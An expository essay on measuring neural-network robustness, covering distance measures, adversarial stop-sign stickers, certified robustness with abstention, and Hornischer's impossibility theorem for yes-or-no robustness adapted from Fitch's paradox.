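# Measuring the robustness of neural networks: robustness radius and probability of robust behaviour

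## What it means for a network to behave robustly on an input

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which engineers set by training it on examples. Networks that recognise images take a picture and return a label, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 45". A network behaves robustly on a picture if small changes to the picture do not change the label. These changes may come from rain, a dirty lens, a worn-out camera or someone deliberately altering the sign. Networks that do well on ordinary test pictures often fail under such changes. Because some of these networks are used in cars and hospitals, engineers want to know how much a picture can change before a given network changes its label. To measure this, they must first define what counts as an input and how to tell a small change from a large one.

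### Inputs, labels and distances

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. Computers store a grey-scale image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, so an image with n pixels is a point in n-dimensional space. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual design, in which the network computes a non-negative score for every possible label, the scores add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. The rule can be simpler when only one label matters. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025), which applies the logic of knowledge to neural networks, uses a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a stop sign. The classifier answers "yes" when this estimate exceeds 0.9.

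A network's behaviour on an input is anything it observably does or fails to do when given that input. Labelling an image "stop sign" is a behaviour, and so is not giving it that label, but the network's internal processes do not count. The input space is the set of inputs that users expect the network to receive, with a distance between any two of them. Hornischer limits it to realistic images, since most combinations of pixel values look like static and do not need a stable label.

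A distance has to satisfy a few conditions, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists. It is never negative, it is zero only between an input and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third input never makes the journey shorter. (Mathematicians call this last condition the triangle inequality.) Research on robustness relies heavily on two distances, both of which start from the change in each pixel:

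L2 distance: √((x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²)

L-infinity distance: the largest of |x₁ − x′₁|, …, |xₙ − x′ₙ|

Brightening every pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.1 produces an image at an L-infinity distance of 0.1 from the original and an L2 distance of √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. If only one pixel is brightened, by 0.2, both distances are 0.2. The two changes are therefore equally large in L2, but the second is twice as large in L-infinity. The gap between the two measures grows with more pixels. In an image of 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an L2 distance of 1, the same as turning one pixel from black to white, but an L-infinity distance of only 0.01.

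Neither distance matches how similar two images look to a person, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no known distance does so perfectly. For example, rotating an image of a sign slightly can change many pixel values, although a person still sees the same sign. Some researchers therefore measure a rotation by its angle instead of by pixel distance. Any figure for how much change a network withstands depends on which measure is used.

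An input lies on the decision boundary of a behaviour if there are inputs arbitrarily close to it on which the network shows the behaviour and others, also arbitrarily close, on which it does not. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a digit that looks partly like a 1 and partly like a 7 may lie on the boundary for the label "7". Lengthening its top stroke slightly would then change the network's label to "7".

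### The altered stop sign

An adversarial example is an input that is close to an ordinary one but that the classifier gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner credit the discovery to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that they could often make a classifier assign an image a label they chose by altering the image very slightly.

The best-known case on the road comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They collected images of a stop sign at many distances and angles, added artificial crops and changes of brightness, and used a computer to search for a single pattern that would make the classifier choose a particular wrong label across all of these views. A mask confined the pattern to patches that resemble graffiti, and the search penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. They then printed the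 pattern and stuck it on a real sign. With only black and white stickers on the sign, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In their demonstrations, the classifier labelled a stop sign "Speed Limit 45".

The experiment is limited because the team built the classifiers themselves. The stickers are also plainly visible, so the change is small only in the sense that a driver would take it for vandalism and still stop.

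Production cars proved harder to attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published methods for hiding signs on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of sign, method and vehicle, 28 showed no effect, although an attack succeeded every time against certain functions. This low success rate seems to be partly because many of these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attacker has to fool the system at every moment it might detect the sign. The attackers also had no access to the cars' networks and prepared their stickers using publicly available ones. The results therefore suggest that the cars resist these attacks, but they are only weak evidence that the networks themselves are robust.

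A decade of research has improved the robustness of neural networks less than one might expect. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count robustness to small, bounded changes to the input among the field's "toy" problems and judge it "largely unsolved".

### Changes by design and changes by chance

A network can fail even when nobody attacks it. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a network that, during development, diagnosed an eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists did. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinic staff had taken them in poor light.

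*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives separate formulas for robustness to adversarial changes and to corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and fog. The first measures how often the classifier is still right under the most harmful change below a certain size. The second averages its accuracy over the corruptions, weighting each by how often it occurs. The two kinds of robustness can differ in practice, as Hendrycks and Dietterich found when a defence that attackers had already learned to bypass still made a network considerably more robust to everyday disturbances.

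Robust behaviour here means that a network's label stays the same when the input changes slightly, whether or not the label is correct. One test shifts a picture sideways one pixel at a time and counts how often the label changes from one frame to the next, regardless of whether it was correct to begin with. A network that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly robust but useless, so robustness can only be one requirement among several.

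### One input or all of them

Local robustness concerns a network's behaviour around a single input. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) give the common definition in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*: a network is locally robust at x, for a distance δ, if it assigns the same label to every input no further than δ from x. This is a yes-or-no property. Fixed-range robustness applies one distance, epsilon, chosen in advance, to all inputs. Behaviour on an input is then robust if it is the same on every input closer than epsilon.

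A manufacturer needs more than this, since its engineers cannot check in advance every picture that a car's camera will take. But in their survey, Wang and colleagues found no agreed definition of global robustness. Some researchers require that the network's numerical scores never differ by more than a set amount between neighbouring inputs. Others average local robustness over a set of test pictures, so high robustness on many pictures can offset low robustness on a few.

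Hornischer's definition is stricter. A behaviour is globally robust if the network shows it robustly at every input where it shows it at all, so a single fragile input violates the condition. This strictness is appealing because a driver who relies on the label "stop sign" wants it to be stable on the picture in front of the car, however robust the network is on average over a test set.

### One network described in three ways

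The alternatives are easy to compare in a small example where each input is a real number x, the distance between two inputs is their absolute difference, and the network outputs "stop sign" exactly when x exceeds 6. We can think of x as measuring how much the object in view looks like a stop sign. The decision boundary is 6, where the network does not output "stop sign".

For the input 8 and a fixed range of 0.5, the inputs to check are those between 7.5 and 8.5. All of them exceed 6, so the network behaves robustly at 8.

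The robustness radius is the distance to the nearest input that the network does not label "stop sign", so it does not depend on a chosen range such as 0.5. Here the nearest such input is 6, which gives a robustness radius of 2.

We can also disturb the input at random and measure how often the label stays the same. Suppose the disturbance follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label changes only if the disturbance is −2 or lower, which happens with probability 0.023, so the probability of robust behaviour is 0.977. The same three calculations for two inputs nearer the boundary give the following results.

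| Input | Same label everywhere within 0.5? | Robustness radius | Probability that the label survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | 2 | 0.977 |
| 7 | yes | 1 | 0.841 |
| 6.3 | no | 0.3 | 0.618 |

The radius and the probability both distinguish 8 from 7, which lies half as far from the boundary, but the yes-or-no answer is the same for both inputs. Unlike the radius, the probability depends on an assumption about the noise. If the standard deviation of the noise is 2 instead of 1, the probability at 8 drops from 0.977 to 0.841, even though the network and the radius do not change.

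These descriptions match questions that researchers already ask. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts robustness research by four questions: whether an adversarial example exists within a given range, how large the range can grow before one appears, which adversarial example produces the highest loss (the training measure of error), and how probable an adversarial example is under random change. The question about loss has no counterpart in the table because loss depends on the network's scores, which can get worse without changing the label. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies the question about probability to medical images and defines robustness as the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged.

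Zhao considers the probability the more practical quantity because many systems operate where nobody is trying to fool them, and it is enough to keep their risk of failure below an acceptable level. This seems right for fog and sensor noise, but it does not apply to an adversary. A probability of 0.977 at the input 8 offers little protection against someone who can shift the input by 2 in either direction, since they will move it down to 6.

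### What stays stable, and under which changes

Freiesleben and Grote offer a general definition that covers all the cases above. They define robustness as the relative stability of a target under interventions on a modifier. The target is what is supposed to stay the same, and the modifier is what is changed. The definition also requires a domain, which is the set of changes considered, and a tolerance, which is how much the target may move. The target is robust if no change in the domain moves it by more than the tolerance.

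In the small example, the target is the label, the modifier is the input, the domain is every input between 7.5 and 8.5, and the tolerance is zero. The definition also explains how two teams could reach such different results on the stop sign without contradicting each other. Eykholt and colleagues' target was the label a classifier gives a single image. In the tests on production cars, the target was the sign that the whole vehicle registers while driving. The statement "the system is robust to stickers" does not specify which of these targets is meant or which stickers are covered.

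Freiesleben and Grote include a tolerance in their account but treat robustness as "a binary predicate" rather than a matter of degree. Once someone has fixed the domain and the tolerance, the target either stays within bounds or it does not. All changes in the domain count equally, so a single failure rules out robustness, however improbable it is. They regard weighting the cases by likelihood as part of uncertainty quantification, which they treat as a separate activity.

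The radius fits this scheme fairly well, because one can find it by widening the domain until the network is no longer robust. The probability fits less well, and Freiesleben and Grote would probably not call it a measure of robustness. Others use the term more loosely. Wang and colleagues' survey notes that a 2022 draft international standard describes robustness as the "degree to which" a system maintains its performance, whereas earlier wording called it an "ability".

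The yes-or-no notion also faces impossibility theorems. Hornischer proves that robust and trustworthy behaviour can meet four plausible requirements together only if it is trivial. With a single fixed range of change, this can mean that the network shows the behaviour on every input or on none. Near the end of the paper, Hornischer asks whether a quantitative description would allow more non-trivial cases, and suggests two quantities, the range of change over which the behaviour persists and "the probability of robust behavior". Does either quantity avoid the theorems, and can anyone calculate it for a network of realistic size?

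## Requiring one fixed range for every input

It is sensible to require that a network give a single input the same label as every input closer to it than a fixed epsilon. Requiring this for all inputs at once is a problem, because a network that uses more than one label must change its label somewhere, and inputs close to that change will fail the requirement.

### What a fixed range offers

Once someone has specified the network, the input, the distance measure and epsilon, the network either meets the requirement or does not, so a program can check it without anyone judging whether two images look alike. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a program that takes a network, an input and an epsilon, and either establishes that the network is robust at that input or returns "unknown". If the network is not robust, a complete verifier also produces an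 input within epsilon of the original that the network labels differently. Complete verification is too slow for large networks, so researchers now concentrate on verifiers that sometimes return "unknown" even when the network is robust.

The requirement also covers the worst change within range, including changes that nobody has tried. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) make this their main argument for fixed ranges in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp is the family of distances that includes L2 and L-infinity.) Researchers have repeatedly shown that a defence against adversarial examples resists the known attacks, only for someone to find a better attack. A proof that no change up to epsilon alters an input's label holds whatever attacks people invent later. Critics object that real attackers are not limited to small pixel changes. Mangal and colleagues reply that resisting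 small changes is a minimum requirement for any network used where security matters, and that the same methods extend to some larger changes, such as a range of rotation angles.

Researchers describe a whole network by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and on which it is robust at the chosen epsilon. When epsilon is zero, this is ordinary accuracy. The measure must include correctness because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a proof of robustness shows only that a label is stable.

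Suppose the test inputs in the small example, where the boundary is 6, are 3, 6.3, 7 and 8, and the network labels all four correctly. With an epsilon of 0.5, the network is robust on all but 6.3, so its robust accuracy is 75%. Robust accuracy is 100% with an epsilon of 0.2 and 50% with an epsilon of 1.5.

For real networks, researchers can often only find lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. *LiST* (2026) explains that the share of inputs with a proof is a lower bound and the share that survives known attacks is an upper bound, since an attack may miss the worst change. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) give both bounds in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The network labelled 77.0% of test images correctly. At an L2 range of 36/255, or about 0.14, the team could prove robustness for 58.4%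 of images, and 69.2% were still labelled correctly under attack, so the true robust accuracy was between these two figures. A network with ordinary training labelled 85.7% of images correctly, but only 31.9% under attack, and the team could not prove robustness for any image.

### A chain of small steps

Hornischer proves a theorem about what happens when global robustness, which allows no fragile inputs, has to hold with a fixed range. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

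1. The input space is path-connected, meaning that one can turn any realistic image into any other by continuous change, without passing through an unrealistic one.
2. Robustness has a fixed range: epsilon is greater than zero and the same for all inputs.
3. Trustworthy behaviour is globally robust.

It follows that behaviour is trustworthy only if it is trivial, meaning that the network shows it on every input or on none. Hornischer does not define trustworthiness any further, and the third assumption is the only fact about it that the proof uses. The result is a special case of the general theorem with four requirements, but it has a short proof of its own.

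Suppose a behaviour is globally robust, and the network shows it on an input s but not on an input t. By the first assumption, a continuous path of realistic inputs runs from s to t. We can pick finitely many inputs along this path, starting with s and ending with t, so that each is closer than epsilon to the next. Since the behaviour is globally robust and the network shows it on s, the network also shows it on the next input. The same argument applies to each input in turn, so the network shows the behaviour on t. This contradicts the choice of t, so no such pair of inputs exists.

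In the small example, if the label "stop sign" were globally robust with an epsilon of 0.5, the network would have to output it at 7.6 because it does so at 8. It would then have to output it at 7.2, 6.8, 6.4 and 6.0, since each input is only 0.4 from the one before. But the network outputs "stop sign" only above 6. Its output at 6.4 is "stop sign", but not robustly, because 6.0 is within range. The same is true of every input between 6 and 6.5.

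Retraining the network can move this fragile strip but cannot remove it. With a threshold of 5, the strip would run from 5 to 5.5. A smaller epsilon makes the strip narrower. With an epsilon of 0.01, it would run from 6 to 6.01, and the chain from 8 down to 6 would need a few hundred steps instead of five. Hornischer notes that the proof works for any notion of similarity, whether or not it comes from a distance, as long as a chain of similar inputs connects any two inputs. Switching to a distance that better matches human perception therefore does not by itself avoid the result.

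Hornischer compares the proof to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Someone feels cold at dawn, warms up very gradually, and feels hot at noon. Suppose that whenever they feel cold, they are in a position to know it. For that knowledge to have a reliable basis, they must also feel cold a millisecond later, when their state is almost the same. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that they still feel cold at noon. Williamson infers that people can feel cold without being in a position to know it. Similarly, a network can output "stop sign" without doing so robustly.

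Hornischer concludes that requiring a fixed range is too strict, since it rules out useful behaviour in all but the simplest tasks. However, the theorem does not show how often a network will receive inputs in the fragile strip. If realistic inputs never fall there, the result may not matter.

### Gaps between the classes

The assumption of a continuous path may not hold. For example, blending a photograph of a stop sign into one of a speed limit sign produces half-transparent mixtures that no camera would capture. Hornischer also gives a version without this assumption. Two inputs belong to the same cluster if a chain of realistic inputs connects them, each closer than epsilon to the next. The proof then works within each cluster, so the network shows a globally robust behaviour either on the whole cluster or nowhere in it.

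This can be harmless. Suppose no realistic input in the small example lies between 5.7 and 6.4. The gap is 0.7 wide, so no chain can cross it when epsilon is 0.5. The network then outputs "stop sign" everywhere in the upper cluster and nowhere in the lower one, as its users want. But if epsilon is 0.8, the two clusters merge and the problem returns.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tests whether real data has such gaps. It measures the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class in CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and part of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs).

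| Dataset | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test images | Usual epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

With a few exceptions, every distance is at least three times the epsilon that researchers usually test. In SVHN, for instance, Yang and colleagues set aside three of 73,257 examples because one image appeared twice with different labels and another was very noisy.

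They also prove that a gap of this kind makes a robust and accurate classifier possible. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. If we move an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class, so its label does not change. If the CIFAR-10 figures held for all images, r could be as large as 0.106, more than three times the usual epsilon.

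*OCCAM* (2024) reports gaps between the 200 classes of another collection, Tiny ImageNet, under several distance measures. It finds that images of different classes are typically some non-zero distance apart. This is weaker than the cluster argument requires, because the gap must be at least epsilon to break every chain.

More seriously, these distances are all between images in a collection, while the theorem covers every image the network may receive. Any finite collection has gaps, as the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 8 leave a gap of 2 around the boundary at 6, but the next input could be 6.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not settle the question for the full distribution of images. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contain almost none. This is reasonable for images like those in the collections, but they also point out that standard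 collections are "quite clean" and mostly lack ambiguous images, such as a dog that looks like a cat.

Hornischer's assumption of a continuous path seems plausible at least for images from a road. As a car approaches a stop sign, the picture changes gradually, with the sign growing from a few pixels to a clear octagon. Every picture in this sequence is realistic, since a camera could take it, and somewhere in the sequence the network must start to output "stop sign".

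Data other than images may have no gap between classes. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that five contained examples with very similar features but different labels. Separating the classes in those five would require discarding 3% to 32% of the examples.

### Declining to answer near the boundary

If the data have no gap, a designer can create one in the output by letting the network abstain. Leino and colleagues call a network globally robust if no two inputs within epsilon of each other receive different labels, not counting abstention as a label. This is weaker than Hornischer's global robustness.

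Any network can be adapted to have this property by making it output its label only when a check has proved that the original network is robust within half of epsilon of the input, and abstain otherwise. If two inputs no more than epsilon apart both receive a label, the point halfway between them is within half of epsilon of each. The original network must therefore give that point the same label as both inputs, so the two labels are the same. In the small example with an epsilon of 0.5, the adapted network outputs "stop sign" above 6.25 and "no stop sign" below 5.75, and abstains in between.

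Leino and colleagues build the check into the network. They calculate an upper limit on how fast each label's score can change as the input changes, and add an extra output for abstention. This output scores highest whenever a change within the fixed range might raise another label's score above the leading label's. Because the limit stays the same after training, checking a new input takes little more computation than running the network. Training also penalises abstentions, so the network learns to keep its decision boundaries away from the training images.

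This is consistent with Hornischer's theorem. The adapted network outputs "stop sign" at 6.3 and abstains at 6.2, so the label is still not robust at 6.3. But a small change can no longer turn "stop sign" directly into "no stop sign". How much this helps depends on what the car does when the network abstains. Slowing down is safer than driving past a stop sign, but Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can trigger abstentions on purpose to make a system less useful. Someone with a few stickers might be able to make cars brake unnecessarily.

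A network that always abstains satisfies Leino and colleagues' definition, so we need to know how often useful networks abstain. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) give figures for three small networks, including one trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. The table shows what happens if each network answers only when their program can certify its label as robust at the given L2 range.

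| Dataset | Epsilon | Correct if it always answers | Answers given | Answers given and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% |

Abstention has almost no downside on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 the network would decline to label more than half of the images. Of the labels it does give, 78% are correct, compared with 57.7% when it labels every image. Better networks abstain less often. Tobler and colleagues cite a more advanced CIFAR-10 network that is both correct and certified on 78.1% of images at the same range.

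Results are worse still on harder tasks and at wider ranges. *LipNeXt* (2026) includes a comparison with earlier networks, one of which labels 41.2% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly. Its labels are both correct and certified for 29.0% of the images at the smallest of three ranges and 12.1% at the largest.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their program because the check can be wrong. They found several errors in the program that Leino and colleagues had released. In one demonstration, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which hardly affects how sensitive the network is to changes in its input. The released program then reported that the classifier was correct and robust on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images at a range of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that range for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

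Their own program comes with a machine-checked proof that it certifies only robust labels. On the MNIST network in the table, it certifies 95.74% of images, compared with 95.76% for the older program. The proof assumes that the network calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round them.

### Checking only the test inputs

We could also require robustness only on a set of test inputs, rather than at every input. Robust accuracy measures this, and a network can reach 100% without contradicting the theorem. In the small example, the network is robust at 3, 7 and 8 with an epsilon of 0.5, so its robust accuracy on those three test inputs is 100%.

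But a proof at 7 covers only the inputs between 6.5 and 7.5, so it does not apply at 6.3. A car's camera will hardly ever take a picture within a typical epsilon of a test image, so the proofs will cover almost none of its pictures.

The test set does support a statistical claim. Mangal and colleagues prove that the share of inputs that are both correct and certified is a lower bound on the network's accuracy against any attacker who stays within epsilon. They assume that inputs of different classes are at least two epsilons apart and that no change within range alters an input's true class. The test set gives only an estimate of this share, but by Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from 10,000 independent inputs is within 1.4 percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. The 95.40% in the table for handwritten digits therefore supports a claim of about 94% for new digits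 from the same source.

The claim covers only inputs "from the same source". The eye-disease network that performed poorly on badly lit images in Thailand had done well during development, and a high robust accuracy on the earlier images would not have covered the new ones. Even when the source stays the same, the claim gives a proportion of inputs and does not identify the fragile ones. A driver sees the same output, "stop sign", at 6.3 as at 8. Running a verifier on each new picture would distinguish the two cases, but the car would then need a rule for pictures that fail the check, which brings back the drawbacks of abstention.

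Robust accuracy also depends heavily on epsilon, which an expert has to choose. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues criticise robust accuracy for this reason, and because passing or failing at one epsilon shows little about how robust the network is on an individual input. For example, a second network might output "stop sign" exactly when the input exceeds 6.4. With an epsilon of 0.5, it also has a perfect score on the test inputs 3, 7 and 8, even though its boundary is only 0.6 away from the input 7, compared with 1 for the original network.

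## The general impossibility theorem for yes-or-no robustness

With a fixed range, every globally robust behaviour is trivial, at least within each cluster of inputs. Hornischer's main result, Theorem 2, limits how far any other yes-or-no definition of robustness can avoid this. The theorem assumes only four principles that robustness and trustworthiness seem to obey, without fixing a definition of either. If the two notions obey all four, trustworthy behaviour is trivial, so anyone who wants useful behaviour to count as trustworthy must reject at least one.

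### A notation for robust behaviour

Let p stand for a behaviour, such as outputting "stop sign". The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Here ¬p means only that the network does not show p, whatever else it does. Three further symbols concern robustness and the range of inputs:

- □p means that the network shows p robustly.
- ◇p means that the network does not robustly lack p. It is short for ¬□¬p.
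- E p means that there is some input on which the network shows p. (Hornischer writes this as a doubled diamond.)

The diamond is the hardest of these symbols to read, but it is easier to follow in the small example, where the network outputs "stop sign" exactly when the input exceeds 6. If robustness has a fixed range of 0.5, the symbols apply as follows.

| Input | p: outputs "stop sign" | □p: does so robustly | ◇p: does not robustly lack it |
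|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | no | no |
| 5.8 | no | no | yes |
| 6.3 | yes | no | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes |

At 5.8 the network does not output "stop sign", but it would if the input rose by slightly more than 0.2. The label's absence at 5.8 is therefore not robust.

The box and diamond come from modal logic, where they usually mean "necessarily" and "possibly". Logicians worked out rules for necessity before they had an agreed definition of it, and Hornischer treats robustness the same way, with undemanding rules. Classical logic applies, and the network's laws, meaning the statements that hold on every input, do not contradict each other. If the network robustly shows p and q together, it robustly shows each of them. Two statements that hold on the same inputs can replace each other after a box. If q holds on every input where p holds, and there is an input with p, then there is an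 input with q. No input makes a contradiction true.

Most modal logics also have a rule that lets us infer □q from □p and □(p → q). Hornischer leaves it out because definitions of robustness based on probability can violate it. The theorem therefore covers some of those definitions too.

### The four principles

Each formula below is a law, so it holds on every input.

| Principle | Formula | Applies to |
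|---|---|---|
| Factivity | □p → p | every behaviour p |
| Robustness | p → □p | every trustworthy p |
| Countermodels | ¬p → E □¬p | every trustworthy p |
| Moore-closure | p ∨ □¬p is also trustworthy | every trustworthy p |

Factivity means that if a network shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour. Factivity holds for any definition that requires robust behaviour to persist on all similar inputs, since every input is similar to itself. It can fail if the behaviour only has to persist with high probability. For example, a network might output "stop sign" on every input near 8, but not on 8 itself. A random change to 8 will almost certainly produce that label, so the label might count as robust at 8 even though the network does not output it there.

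To cover such cases, Hornischer also proves the theorem from a weaker principle, weak factivity, which has two parts and concerns only trustworthy behaviour:

- □p → ◇p: the network never robustly shows and robustly lacks p on the same input.
- □◇p → ◇p: if it is robustly the case that p is not robustly absent, then p is not robustly absent.

Both parts follow from Factivity, but a definition can satisfy them without satisfying Factivity itself.

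The Robustness principle is that trustworthy behaviour is globally robust. Hornischer points out that an expert group of the European Commission requires trustworthy AI to be robust, and also draws on a comparison with knowledge. Vandenburgh (2023) develops this comparison in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, using the example of a classifier that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays partly from the space above the patient's shoulders. The classifier might be right most of the time, but Vandenburgh argues that we can trust an output only if we are in a position to know that it is correct, and that we know something only if we could not easily have been wrong. For example, someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock does not know the time, because the same method would have misled them a minute earlier.

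This comparison only partly supports the Robustness principle. A stopped clock is stable, but it goes wrong because its reading stays the same when the correct time changes. To avoid error, a classifier needs to give similar cases the same label only if their correct label is the same. Near a real border between two classes, it may need to give them different labels.

Reliabilists would reject the principle altogether. They hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, so a highly accurate network could deserve trust despite a few fragile inputs. Vandenburgh replies with a legal example. If one company runs 80% of a city's buses, that figure alone does not justify holding it liable for a crash involving an unidentified bus, although blaming it would usually be correct.

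The Countermodels principle is a minimal requirement of falsifiability. If the network lacks a trustworthy behaviour on some input, there must be at least one input on which it robustly lacks it. When a digit is halfway between a 1 and a 7 and the network doesn't label it "7", a small change to the image may change that. The principle only requires some other input on which the network robustly avoids the label "7". Hornischer suggests a clearly written 2 or an entirely black image.

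Moore-closure takes its name from sentences such as "it is raining, but I do not know that it is". These can be true, but the speaker can never know them. The counterpart for a network is ¬p ∧ ◇p, which means that the network lacks p, but not robustly. An input is trickable into p if this formula holds at that input, since a small change may then trick the network into showing p. With a fixed range of 0.5, the inputs trickable into "stop sign" are those above 5.5 and up to 6. An input is not trickable if p ∨ □¬p holds, which means that the network either shows p already or robustly lacks it.

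The principle allows trickable inputs. It only requires that if p is trustworthy, being "not trickable into p" is also trustworthy, wherever the network has that property. Hornischer argues that anyone who trusts a label needs some reason to think that small changes will not easily produce it, and that this reason also makes the absence of tricks trustworthy.

### The paradox behind the proof

The proof adapts an argument that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces the argument to an anonymous referee's report from 1945, whose author turned out to be Alonzo Church.

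The argument is against the view that every truth is knowable, which appeals to philosophers who tie truth to the possibility of verifying it. Suppose a certain pebble weighs 31 grams and nobody ever finds out. Then it is true that "the pebble weighs 31 grams and nobody ever knows this". If every truth is knowable, someone could know this one. But that person would know the pebble's weight, which would make the second half of the sentence false, and nobody can know a falsehood. The same reasoning applies to any truth that nobody ever knows, so if every truth is knowable, every truth is known by someone at some time, which is absurd.

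Hornischer keeps the logic and changes what the symbols mean.

| Knowledge | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Someone knows p | The network shows p robustly |
| It is possible that p | The network shows p on some input |
| Every truth is knowable | If trustworthy behaviour is absent anywhere, it is robustly absent somewhere |
| There is a truth that nobody knows | There is an absence that is not robust |
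| For every truth, someone knows it | Every absence of trustworthy behaviour is robust |

### The proof step by step

Suppose that p is trustworthy and that at least one input is trickable into p.

1. Let q be the behaviour p ∨ □¬p, or "not trickable into p". By Moore-closure, q is trustworthy.
2. The network lacks q on the trickable input. By Countermodels, there is an input s on which it robustly lacks q. In symbols, □(¬p ∧ ◇p) holds at s.
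3. If the network robustly shows two things together, it robustly shows each of them. So □¬p and □◇p both hold at s.
4. By weak factivity, □◇p implies ◇p, which means that p is not robustly absent at s. But □¬p means that p is robustly absent at s. This is a contradiction, so no input is trickable into p.
5. It follows that wherever p is not robustly absent, the network shows p. In symbols, ◇p → p.
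6. The Robustness principle adds p → □p, and weak factivity adds □p → ◇p. The three statements ◇p, p and □p therefore hold on exactly the same inputs.

Steps 1 to 4 are Fitch's lemma applied to robustness. The small example shows why an input can be trickable but not robustly trickable. For the input 5.8 to be robustly trickable, every input between 5.3 and 6.3 would have to be trickable, and therefore lack the label "stop sign". But then no change of less than 0.5 to 5.8 could produce the label, so 5.8 would not be trickable, which is a contradiction.

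### What trivial behaviour means here

The theorem's conclusion is that □p ↔ ◇p is a law for every trustworthy p. This means that on each input, the network either robustly shows p or robustly lacks it. There is no decision boundary, since an input on the boundary would do neither.

Being trivial in the sense of Theorem 2 is a weaker condition than being present on every input or on none. In the earlier case with a gap between 5.7 and 6.4 and a fixed range of 0.5, the label "stop sign" is trivial because it is robust above the gap and robustly absent below it.

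Hornischer accepts that triviality can be welcome when such a gap separates the classes, but objects that the theorem also applies to tasks without one.

### Why a fixed range collapses

Fixed-range robustness satisfies all four principles if we count every globally robust behaviour as trustworthy. Factivity holds because each input is at distance zero from itself, and the Robustness principle holds because of what we chose to count as trustworthy.

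The other two principles depend on distance being the same in both directions. Suppose p is globally robust and the network does not show p on s. If the network showed p on some input closer than epsilon to s, it would show p robustly there, and therefore on s as well. So there is no such input, and p is robustly absent on s. This proves Countermodels, with s itself as the required input. It also proves Moore-closure, because the absence of p is always robust, so no input is trickable, and a behaviour that the network shows on every input is globally robust.

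Theorem 2 then applies, and the earlier results about fixed ranges follow from it.

Hornischer takes this as some support for the principles, since they are true on the most straightforward definition of robustness. The support is weak for Countermodels and Moore-closure, because they hold with a fixed range only because every absence of a globally robust behaviour is already robust, a collapse that a better definition should avoid.

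### Which principle to give up

Rejecting Factivity does not help, because its weaker version is enough for the proof. Rejecting the Robustness principle would avoid the theorem but mean trusting labels that a small change can overturn. The main choice is therefore between rejecting Countermodels and rejecting Moore-closure.

The Countermodels condition is hard to deny for an ordinary label, since a network that does not robustly avoid outputting "7" on a black image can hardly be trusted when it does output "7". The condition is even easier to satisfy if a "state" includes the network as well as the input, as Hornischer's framework allows, because then it is enough that some network robustly lacks the behaviour on some input.

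But the proof applies Countermodels to the behaviour "not trickable into p" rather than to an ordinary label. Requiring a clear counterexample is reasonable for a label such as "7". For "not trickable into p", however, the counterexample must be a clear borderline case, an input that is robustly trickable. Steps 3 and 4 show that no such input can exist under any definition that satisfies weak factivity.

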